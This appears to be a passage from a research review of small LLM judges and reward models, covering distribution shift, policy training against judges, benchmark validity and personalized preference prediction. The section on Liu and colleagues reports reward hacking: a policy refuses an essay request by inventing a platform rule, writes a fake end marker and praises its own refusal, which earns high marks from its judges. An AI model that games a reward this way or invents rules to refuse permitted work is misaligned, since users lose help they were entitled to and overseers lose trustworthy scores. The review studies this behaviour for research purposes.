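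Translating the prompt may have had little effect because the model makes little use of the prompt. In another test, LeVine and colleagues replaced words at random, and even a completely random prompt lowered accuracy less than they expected. A model that can judge a summary almost as well without the original text is probably relying on general signs of quality, such as fluency. If so, it would fail to notice when a fluent summary describes the wrong text.

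These results are consistent with the larger effect of new questions in Singh and colleagues' tests, because the two teams changed different things. Translation changes the language of every response and can lower its quality. Singh and colleagues used unseen questions from the same source as the training questions, so the judges lost only the benefit of having seen the questions before.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two rewards, r₁ and r₂, with this score:

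energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The score is high when both rewards are low, which the researchers take as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, the score would be higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too unreliable for deciding which individual verdicts to trust, but a developer could use the average score to detect a large change in the inputs.

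### When a policy learns from the judge

Suppose a policy learns from a judge that is right on 80% of story pairs and makes its mistakes at random. The bad updates will partly cancel out, and the policy will still improve. A second judge might have the same accuracy on those pairs but make most of its mistakes by preferring stories with a twist ending. This judge will do much more damage, because the policy will learn to add twists everywhere.

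Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's score from the judge keeps rising while its writing gets worse. A fixed test set can't fully predict this because it contains few of the responses the policy will eventually produce.

Raychev and colleagues studied this with their creative writing judges. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. They dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out and trained the policy on the rest with DPO. This is called online DPO because the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

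The judges and policies were all Qwen3 models, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Every ten steps, they saved a sample of the policy's stories. The 32-billion-parameter reference judge that had labelled the smaller judges' training data then compared the samples, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one policy's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning a comparison is:

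1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
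| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The lead averaged 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons, and repeating the training could give different results.

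The policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In a separate set of ratings with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 at step 320, while the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961. By step 460, the first policy had fallen to 501, and the reference would prefer its earlier stories about 85% of the time. Over the same period, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so a developer tracking only that rating would have thought the policy was still improving.

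The ratings can change a lot in a few steps. At step 450, the policy trained with the reasoning judge was rated 577, while the one whose reasoning judge was untrained was rated 414. Ten steps later, their ratings were 501 and 542. Peak ratings may therefore partly reflect luck, but averaging each policy's five best samples also put the answer-only judges ahead in seven of eight settings.

More training could also make a judge less useful. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with a 4B reasoning judge saved at different stages of its training. The version from step 250 produced a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it agreed with the reference on fewer of the fixed pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

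Using a larger judge usually helped, even when the original judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest policies were still near their peaks at the end of training.

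### Whose preferences did the policies learn?

Reasoning may not be what made the judges worse at training policies, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The reference was also an answer-only model from the same family, trained with SFT, so it may share habits with the smaller answer-only judges and reward policies for satisfying them.

Raychev and colleagues checked this with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). The check is too small to confirm or rule out a modest advantage. With 4B judges, the answer-only side won only 17 of 40 comparisons, although the reference had given it a clear lead.

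The stories also suggest that a high rating doesn't necessarily mean good writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best sample began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, which a person reading several would notice.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the 0-to-9 scores given by a reference judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, then used the Qwen3 judges to train three policies with GRPO. The answer-only judges learned from the scores alone. The main reasoning judges first learned to copy the reference's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

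The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the reference and what happened to the policies trained with them. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' marks from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
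| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B reasoning, copied the reference first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, copied the reference first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed data was nearly useless for telling these judges apart. Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge failed, while the reference gave high ratings to policies trained with a judge that had almost the lowest agreement.

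But the policies with rising marks had not learned to write well. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay about habits for success, the policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade essays. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge gave such responses high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

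The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with one from a baseline model on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a popular chatbot benchmark. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The two studies may agree more than their main results suggest. In both, the judge most like the reference did best. Raychev and colleagues' best judges shared the reference's answer-only format and training method, and Liu and colleagues' best judges had copied the reference's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained with those judges failed in much the same way as policies trained with answer-only judges.

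A policy that learns to exploit one judge will also exploit a reference judge with the same weaknesses, and its rating will go up. Neither team had people compare the finished policies, so we don't know which kind of judge trains policies that people prefer.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better policy?

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness to pairwise judging. They used their 4-billion-parameter pointwise judge, CE-RM-4B, to train a Qwen3-8B policy with GRPO. The table compares CE-RM-4B with CompassJudger-1, an older pointwise judge with 32 billion parameters, and with a version of CE-RM-4B that writes separate criteria for each response. The last three columns show scores on parts of Arena-Hard.

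| Judge used for training | Average on five judge benchmarks | Version 0.1 | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 56.5% | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Separate criteria | – | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4% | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Here the judge with the better benchmark score did train the better policy. But while the judge led by 21 points on the benchmarks, its policy led by only 3 points on the first version of Arena-Hard. With four responses per prompt during training instead of eight, the policy's lead was 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

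The comparison with separate criteria is more useful because the two judges had similar training. Using the same criteria for every response to a prompt added 5.5 points on the first version and 9.2 on creative writing. This makes sense because GRPO needs comparable scores within each group.

Hu and colleagues didn't train a policy with a pairwise judge, so their experiment doesn't show that pairwise judging causes the gap. Arena-Hard also relies on a language model's verdicts, and it can give high scores to useless responses, as it did with Liu and colleagues' policy. Hu and colleagues stopped after 250 steps, whereas the scores of Liu and colleagues' policies began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000. The same kind of trick is therefore less likely here, but the experiment also provides little evidence about longer training.

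Malik and colleagues found almost no link between a scalar reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, once the two were well matched. Eight such reward models scored between 55.5% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate model produced the best policy. However, the policies' scores were so close that there was little difference for accuracy to predict.

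Checking a generative judge's reasoning as well as its verdict may better predict the quality of the policy it trains. *R-Align* (2026) compared judges' scores on HelpSteer3 with the quality of the policies they trained. The correlation was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for a score that also reflected the soundness of the reasoning, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This would fit the finding that judges often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. But the judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to make a correlation look weak.

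The gap can be even wider when a reward model has to guide a response as the policy writes it. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied scalar models that learn individual users' preferences. Training a separate policy for each user would be expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, in which one shared policy proposes several next tokens and picks one by combining its own probability with the reward. The reward model was trained to compare whole responses but now has to score unfinished ones, which is another shift from its training data.

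In one of their tests, a model wrote the title of a research paper from its abstract, in the author's style. They compared each title with the author's own using ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Reward model's pairwise accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Personalised model (LoRE) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
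| General model, reward from the last token | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| General model, reward averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| Similar examples from the same user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Reward models that differed by 19 points in accuracy led to equally good titles, and one of the most accurate models made the titles much worse. Showing the policy some of the user's earlier titles worked best. The general model with 85.0% accuracy gave the titles it had guided a 99.9% win rate over the unguided ones.

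Rezk and colleagues conclude that reward model accuracy is a broken measure for this purpose. Their evidence is strong for this use of a reward model but weaker for others. The two models that tied at 46.0 barely improved on using no reward model, so the guidance may have been too weak for their accuracy to matter. ROUGE-1 also gives a low score to a good title that uses different words from the reference.

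Benchmarks can predict policy quality when they resemble the eventual task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores track policy quality better than other benchmarks do. Both papers tested their own benchmarks, so other researchers still need to check whether these links hold for new judges and policies.

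## How well do small models judge when people want different things?

Without further training, small instruction-tuned models predict an individual's preferences only slightly better than chance, partly because the judge usually doesn't know whose preferences it is predicting. But scalar models with no more information do much better on the same pairs after training on choices by similar users. Small models also do better when the prompt makes the preference clear, although one model can then score from 44% to 67% depending on how the developer extracts its verdict.

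### Real users' choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from two collections of real choices. The first comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The second is PRISM, a set of conversations between chatbots and people around the world, many about values or controversial subjects, in which participants rated each response from 1 to 100.

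The benchmark contains 1,338 preference pairs from 131 Arena users and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users. Half of the users are reserved for testing, and the judge has to predict their most recent choices. The table gives the June 2025 scores, with 95% margins of error, for three Llama models that reasoned before choosing and had no information about the user.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
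| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% ± 4.1 | 51.7% ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |

On Chatbot Arena, the 8B model's result is compatible with guessing, and the three models are too close to rank. The true margins of error are probably wider than those given, which appear to treat two verdicts on the same pair as independent. The percentages fit 284 test pairs judged in both orders (54.23%, for example, is 308 out of 568), and the margins are about what 568 independent verdicts would give.

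PRISM has far more pairs, so its results are more precise. All three models did better than chance on it, but even the 70B model was right only about 54% of the time.

### Why the scores are so low

Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations where reasonable people would probably agree on the best answer. Finally, they ran five larger judges on every pair in both orders and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

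This last filter lowers scores by design. Suppose the five judges agree on 40% of the pairs, and the model being tested is right on 80% of those and 55% of the rest, which is 65% overall. Removing the pairs on which the five agree lowers its score to 55%, although its judgment is no worse. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the five judges, so the filter removed pairs that were easy for this model in particular. That may be one reason it did so little better than the small models.

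Trained models do better on the hard pairs, however. Ryan and colleagues trained scalar models on the unfiltered Arena and PRISM data, leaving out the choices to be predicted. The 8B version scored 68.3% on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM, which is 14.6 and 11.5 points higher than the prompted 8B judge. It had no information about who the user was. Its training data included some earlier choices by the test users but didn't identify them, so it could hardly have learned their individual tastes.

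The people in these datasets must therefore share many preferences that the prompted judges missed. Llama's general standard for a good answer apparently differs from theirs, and a developer can correct for that without personalization.

### Inferring a persona from past choices

SynthesizeMe, the method in the paper's title, gives a judge information about the user without training the judge. It needs only some of the user's past choices, and it works in three steps:

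1. The model looks at past pairs, reasons about which response the user would prefer, and discards the reasoning when it picks the wrong one. It repeats this on ten random subsets and keeps the reasoning that best helps it predict other choices by the same user.
2. From this reasoning, the model writes a persona, a short description of what the user seems to like.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model searches in the same way for the most informative past choices to use as examples.

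The judge's prompt then includes the persona and the examples before each new pair. The first step resembles STaR, except that the successful arguments go into a prompt instead of a training set.

| Information about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: none | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Chatbot Arena: running list of facts from past chats | 52.3% | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| Chatbot Arena: SynthesizeMe | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
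| PRISM: none | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| PRISM: demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| PRISM: SynthesizeMe | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

SynthesizeMe raised the 8B judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 7.9 points and the 3B judge's by only 0.5. Nearly half of the 8B judge's gain came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Ryan and colleagues used to optimise the instructions for writing personas. When they optimised the instructions on the 8B model itself, the judge scored 57.9%.

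The 3B model wrote worse personas than the larger models. PRISM participants had said at the start what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. It judged that 26.5% of the 3B model's personas did, compared with 50.2% of the 8B model's and 56.1% of the 70B model's.

These rates overstate how well the personas capture individual users. For the two larger models, a persona matched a randomly chosen user's statement 46% to 47% of the time, so the 8B model's personas fit their own users only slightly better than they fit anyone else. The largest groups of personas described people who like analytical depth or well-structured information, which is true of many Arena users. Some of the 8B judge's improvement may therefore have come from learning what these users like in general, as the scalar model did. Testing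 the judge with a different user's persona and examples would show how much.

The 3B model also seems to have had trouble using the information. When Ryan and colleagues had one model write the prompts and another judge, accuracy depended mostly on the judge. Prompts written by the 3B model even helped GPT-4o-mini. Oddly, the 3B judge gained 3.3 points on PRISM from plain demographic details, much more than from a persona. Perhaps a small model can use a few short facts more easily than a page of description and examples.

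Showing the judge more past choices helps, at least when the judge is a large model. With the 70B model on Chatbot Arena, each extra past choice added about 0.8 points, and five were enough to beat the judge that had none.

### Training a judge to personalize

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, *P-GenRM*, to do this inference itself. It reads three of a user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants in the current situation, and turns this description into criteria with weights that add up to 100. It then scores each response against the criteria. In one example, the judge gave creativity and depth a weight of 10 when a user asked about music, and gave philosophical engagement a weight of 15 when the same user asked about moral responsibility.

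Training began with evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. The judge first learned to imitate the ones that reached the right verdict, then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1 if the verdict is right

Coverage is another model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the preferences that the user stated or a model inferred. The judge doesn't see these preferences, so it has to work them out from past choices. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increased.

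Zhang and colleagues presented the judge at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. All the models in the table are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Scalar model, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Scalar model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

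P-GenRM beat the prompted judge by 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 13.3 on PRISM, but it beat the scalar model that was given no information about the user by only 5.5 and 2.0 points. The standard errors were around 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 on PRISM, so the 95% margins are roughly 4 and 1.2 points. Personalization probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

The judge also needed enough history. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two, it did worse than the scalar model.

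To get the average of 24 scores, the researchers sorted users into 50 groups, sampled 16 evaluations for the user, and added eight based on the preferences of similar users. The similar users contributed little. Averaging 32 evaluations for the user alone gave 75.6% and 67.7%, while using only the eight from similar users gave 66.9% and 57.7%, below the basic judge. Even users grouped as similar seem to want fairly different things.

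The PRISM groups had between 18 and 930 samples. When every group counted equally, P-GenRM scored 65.2%, almost the same as its overall accuracy, so it doesn't seem to work well only for the majority. Its accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

### New users and new conversations

PersonalRewardBench tests judges on users who were not in the training set, but those users come from the same two sources as the training users. To test P-GenRM on less familiar data, the researchers used LaMP-QA, a set of questions from users who had explained in detail what they wanted to know. Six language models answered each question, and three large judges with access to the users' requirements ranked the six models. P-GenRM had to reproduce that ranking from three past interactions per user.

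The measure was Spearman's correlation, which for six items is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 35

P-GenRM averaged 0.638 over three subjects, compared with 0.524 for untrained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size. This is thin evidence for what the paper calls strong generalization to new users. The sum of squared rank differences is always even, so ρ can change only in steps of 2/35, or 0.057. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B in two subjects and one step behind in the other. The test also ranks language models over a whole subject, so a judge could score well by knowing which models generally write good answers, without understanding any one user.

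In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of novelty, where a user starts a conversation unlike any they have had before. Someone who wants short answers about shopping may want long ones about philosophy. EpiPersona tries to separate lasting tastes from those that depend on the subject. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B converts each past choice into a vector (a list of numbers), and the method replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook shared by all users. The model then uses these entries and the new conversation to write a description of what the user will want, which a larger judge uses to choose.

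In the March 2026 results, no user appeared in both training and testing, and no test conversation appeared in the user's history. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the descriptions raised accuracy on PRISM from 56.3% to 59.4%. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1%, each with a margin of about 4 points. When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, EpiPersona lost 4.3 points, while SynthesizeMe and another text-based method lost 14 to 18 points. EpiPersona's smaller loss is the better evidence that the codes capture something lasting about a user.

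Baseline scores on this benchmark are also sensitive to the test setup. Without user information, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2% on Chatbot Arena in this paper and 56.7% in Ryan and colleagues' tests, on what appear to be the same pairs. The judging prompt probably explains most of this 7.5-point difference, which is larger than the gain this judge got from either SynthesizeMe or EpiPersona.

EpiPersona also has a scalar version, which scored 58.5% on PRISM and 57.5% on Chatbot Arena with an 8B base, and slightly more with a 3B base. It beat the other personalized scalar models in the comparison, but the ordinary scalar model that Ryan and colleagues trained on the unfiltered data had scored higher, at 64.3% and 68.3%. Training on a large set of other people's choices improved accuracy more than modeling each user's own choices did.

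### Newer models

Some newer small models score higher even without user information. Ryan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 61.4% on Chatbot Arena without it, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B with SynthesizeMe. Adding SynthesizeMe raised Qwen3-8B's score only to 61.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% without SynthesizeMe and 66.4% with it. Ryan and colleagues suspect that the newest Gemini models were trained on Chatbot Arena's published data, which would make this part of the benchmark too easy for them. The same could be true of Qwen3.

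Newer or larger models had much less of an advantage on PRISM. Qwen3-8B scored 55.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%, while o3 scored 56.3% in the P-GenRM tests. Not knowing the user may have limited all three, but it can't fully explain their scores, because the scalar models scored about 64% on PRISM without knowing the user either.

*Personalized RewardBench*, a separate benchmark from April 2026, tests more recent models. For each of 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's requirements and one that avoided them. The judges saw only the question and the responses. Averaged over three subjects, a small trained judge was about as accurate as some of the large commercial models. The R3 judges, which are Qwen3 models trained to reason about responses, scored 65.9% with 4 billion parameters, 68.1% with 8 billion and 69.6% with 14 billion. GPT-5.1 scored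 67.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.6%.

These scores are higher than those on PRISM, but they may reflect less knowledge of personal taste than they seem to. Human raters scored the preferred responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness on average and the others 4.3 to 4.6, so a judge could raise its score by picking the response that was better in general. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" in each response reached 61% to 65% after training on similar pairs.

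Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, probably because the models had never trained on such input. When a separately trained model first converted each history into a list of likely requirements, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often improved slightly.

### When the prompt makes the preference clear

In the benchmarks above, the judge has to guess what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) removes most of that guesswork by writing the preference into the prompt. Its 1,097 instances cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and each starts from an ordinary question.

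Zhou and Li describe style on five dimensions, each with five levels: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. For every question, they chose four combinations of levels that were far apart. The differences in level between any two combinations add up to at least 8 out of a possible 20. One of seven language models then wrote a response in each style.

Next, a language model was given the four responses together and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response would be best. These prompts don't name the style. For a question about armed robbery, one user is preparing documents for a criminal case and needs a precise definition, while another has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Finally, a model paraphrased each prompt twice, giving 12 prompts and four responses per instance.

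In this design, each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A judge that ignores the prompt and never gives ties will therefore get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-4 choices right. A general preference for long or well-written answers does not raise its score.

### One model, four read-outs

Zhou and Li tested the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four ways. The table includes the best scalar model for comparison.

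| Model and read-out | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probability of the response | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, listwise ranking | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pointwise score from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The generative verifier's probability of "yes" gave the best results. The pointwise judge also sees one response at a time but scored 23 points lower, which is below chance, probably because ties count as errors. The model could evidently tell the responses apart to some extent, but scoring them with whole numbers from 1 to 10 lost much of that information.

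The second method doesn't ask for a judgement at all. It measures how likely the model would be to write the response itself:

score = sum over tokens of 0.93^(i − 1) × log(probability of token i)

Each token counts 0.93 times as much as the one before. About half of the weight falls on the first ten tokens and 90% on the first 32, while the responses average several hundred tokens. So this read-out reached 61.3% almost entirely from the opening sentence or two. The opening is enough to tell a legal definition from a chat with teenagers, but the read-out would miss a response that starts well and then drifts into the wrong style.

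Other small models showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B scored 67.1% as a verifier, 59.9% by response probability, 57.8% listwise and 45.0% pointwise, so a newer generation of the same family made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 50.1% listwise, about the same as guessing, and 30.0% pointwise.

Zhou and Li take the low best-of-4 scores as a sign that reward models can't reliably pick the best of several responses. That's true in absolute terms, since even the best model was wrong half the time. But the verifier got 43.8% of the best-of-4 questions right, while a judge with an independent 66.8% chance of ranking the correct response above each of its three rivals would get only 30%. When the verifier ranked the correct response above one rival, it tended to rank it above the others too.

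The verifier was least accurate on writing, at 62.4%, compared with 70.9% on chat. The writing responses averaged 1,454 tokens, and Zhou and Li suggest that long responses distract generative judges.

### How much a larger model helps

Zhou and Li also tested two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only with listwise and pointwise judging. Qwen3-235B with listwise judging scored highest, at 69.8% on pairs and 49.3% on best-of-4. These scores are 3.0 and 5.5 points above the 7B verifier's, and Zhou and Li conclude that scale gives only a limited gain.

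The comparison varies both model size and read-out method. With the read-out held fixed, going from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-235B raised pairwise accuracy from 58.2% to 69.8% listwise and from 43.8% to 58.1% pointwise. These results don't show how the large model would do as a verifier, but they do show that a developer with a small model can get most of the way to a large model's listwise score by reading out the probability of "yes".

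### The same wish in other words

RMGAP uses paraphrases to test whether a judge keeps its ranking when a prompt is reworded. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three versions of a prompt lead to the same order of the four responses. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 34.6% with the verifier, 1.6% with listwise ranking, and between 44% and 50% with the other two read-outs. The best scalar model on pairs scored 58.0%, and Qwen3-235B scored 16.3% with listwise ranking.

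A score of 1.6% is close to random, since three random rankings of four items would agree 0.17% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute the low score to the 24 possible rankings, which give small changes in wording many chances to alter the result. However, they also shuffled the responses before showing them to the listwise judge, so the order probably changed along with the wording. Small models are often sensitive to order, so the paraphrases may not be the only cause.

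High consistency isn't always a good sign. A judge that ignored the prompt or gave every response the same mark would be perfectly consistent. Two DPO models scored 56% and 59% on consistency, about the same as the best scalar model, but they picked the right response in only 54% to 55% of pairs.

### Synthetic preferences and real ones

Language models wrote all of RMGAP's responses and tailored prompts, and other models removed the instances where the match seemed weak. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the text may lack the variety of real human writing and that the five style dimensions leave out factors such as culture and personal background. They inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand but report no accuracy for human judges, so it is hard to know how accurate a good judge could be.

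The prompts could also reveal the correct answer. The model that wrote each prompt was given the matching response, so the two may share details unrelated to style. If a prompt mentions a workshop for teenagers and only one response addresses teenagers, a judge can pick the right response by matching words.

Real users are harder to predict even when they say what they want. On *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time once it had the requirements used to write the responses. P-GenRM reports a similar test of o3 on a sample of PRISM, where accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% when o3 received the user's own description of the style they wanted and their weights for qualities such as factuality and creativity, and inferred a persona before choosing. A general description of what someone wants from a chatbot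 leaves out a lot about what they want for a particular question, and people don't always choose what they said they would.

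## What happens when the prompt does not say what is wanted?

An underspecified prompt leaves out information that a judge needs to tell which response is better. For example, if someone asks whether coffee is good for them, the best answer may depend on whether they have high blood pressure. Users who write the same prompt will prefer different responses, and even a good judge will be wrong about some of them if the prompt is all it has to infer what they want.

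### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose 65% of the people who might send a prompt prefer response A, and the judge sees only the prompt and the two responses. If the judge picks A with probability q, its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person is:

0.65q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.35 + 0.30q

If 65% of the people who send a prompt prefer response A, a judge is most accurate when it always picks A, and it will be right 65% of the time. A larger model or more votes can't improve on this, because nothing in the input shows who is asking. A judge that picked A 65% of the time, to match the split in preferences, would be right only 54.5% of the time.

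Let p be the share of people who prefer A on each pair. The ceiling for a whole test is then:

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If half the pairs split people 90/10 and the other half 55/45, the ceiling is (90 + 55) / 2 = 72.5%.

The ceiling on the judge's accuracy depends on the information it is given. If everyone who prefers A is a beginner and everyone who prefers B is an expert, telling the judge whether the user is a beginner or an expert raises the ceiling to 100%.

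The ceiling also depends on how the dataset's creators chose the label. If the label is the majority vote of three people, A wins a 65/35 pair with probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, or 72%. With a very large panel, A would nearly always win and the ceiling would approach 100%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the average majority share for four datasets. The last column shows the share calculated for voters who all choose by coin toss.

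| Dataset | Voters | Average votes per pair | Majority share | With coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |

Small panels appear to agree more than the population they come from, so the majority shares are not reliable ceilings. HelpSteer2's 74% is barely above what coin tosses would give. MultiPref's 63% is below what they would give, probably because of how the researchers handled ties. Only the figure for summaries of Reddit posts is good evidence that people mostly agreed.

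A judge's own mistakes add to the unavoidable ones. Halpern and colleagues measure the judge's own mistakes with regret, which is the share of people the judge's choice disappoints minus the share the best possible choice would disappoint. If 65% of people prefer A and 35% prefer B, picking B has a regret of 65 − 35 = 30 points, and picking A has none.

Suppose a judge takes the test with the 72.5% ceiling and picks the less popular response on a quarter of the 90/10 pairs, but makes no other mistakes. It scores 62.5%. Of its 37.5 points of error, 27.5 were unavoidable and 10 came from those picks. If it had instead picked the less popular response on every 55/45 pair, it would have lost only 5 points to avoidable error. Researchers need several people's votes on each pair to separate avoidable from unavoidable error.

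### Reversing the preference

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test on which a judge can score at most 50% unless it knows what the user wants. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses to each prompt and two criteria that favour opposite responses. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other is discussion of the economic impact on the food industry.

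Every pair appears once with each criterion, so a judge that ignores the criterion is right once and wrong once. RMGAP later applied a similar idea to sets of four responses. A second version of the test replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as the user being a student writing the essay for a nutrition class. In a small check, people agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria examples and 95% of the scenarios.

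The researchers also used Multifaceted Bench, a set of 918 pairs in which the context is a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot). All the models in the table scored each response separately.

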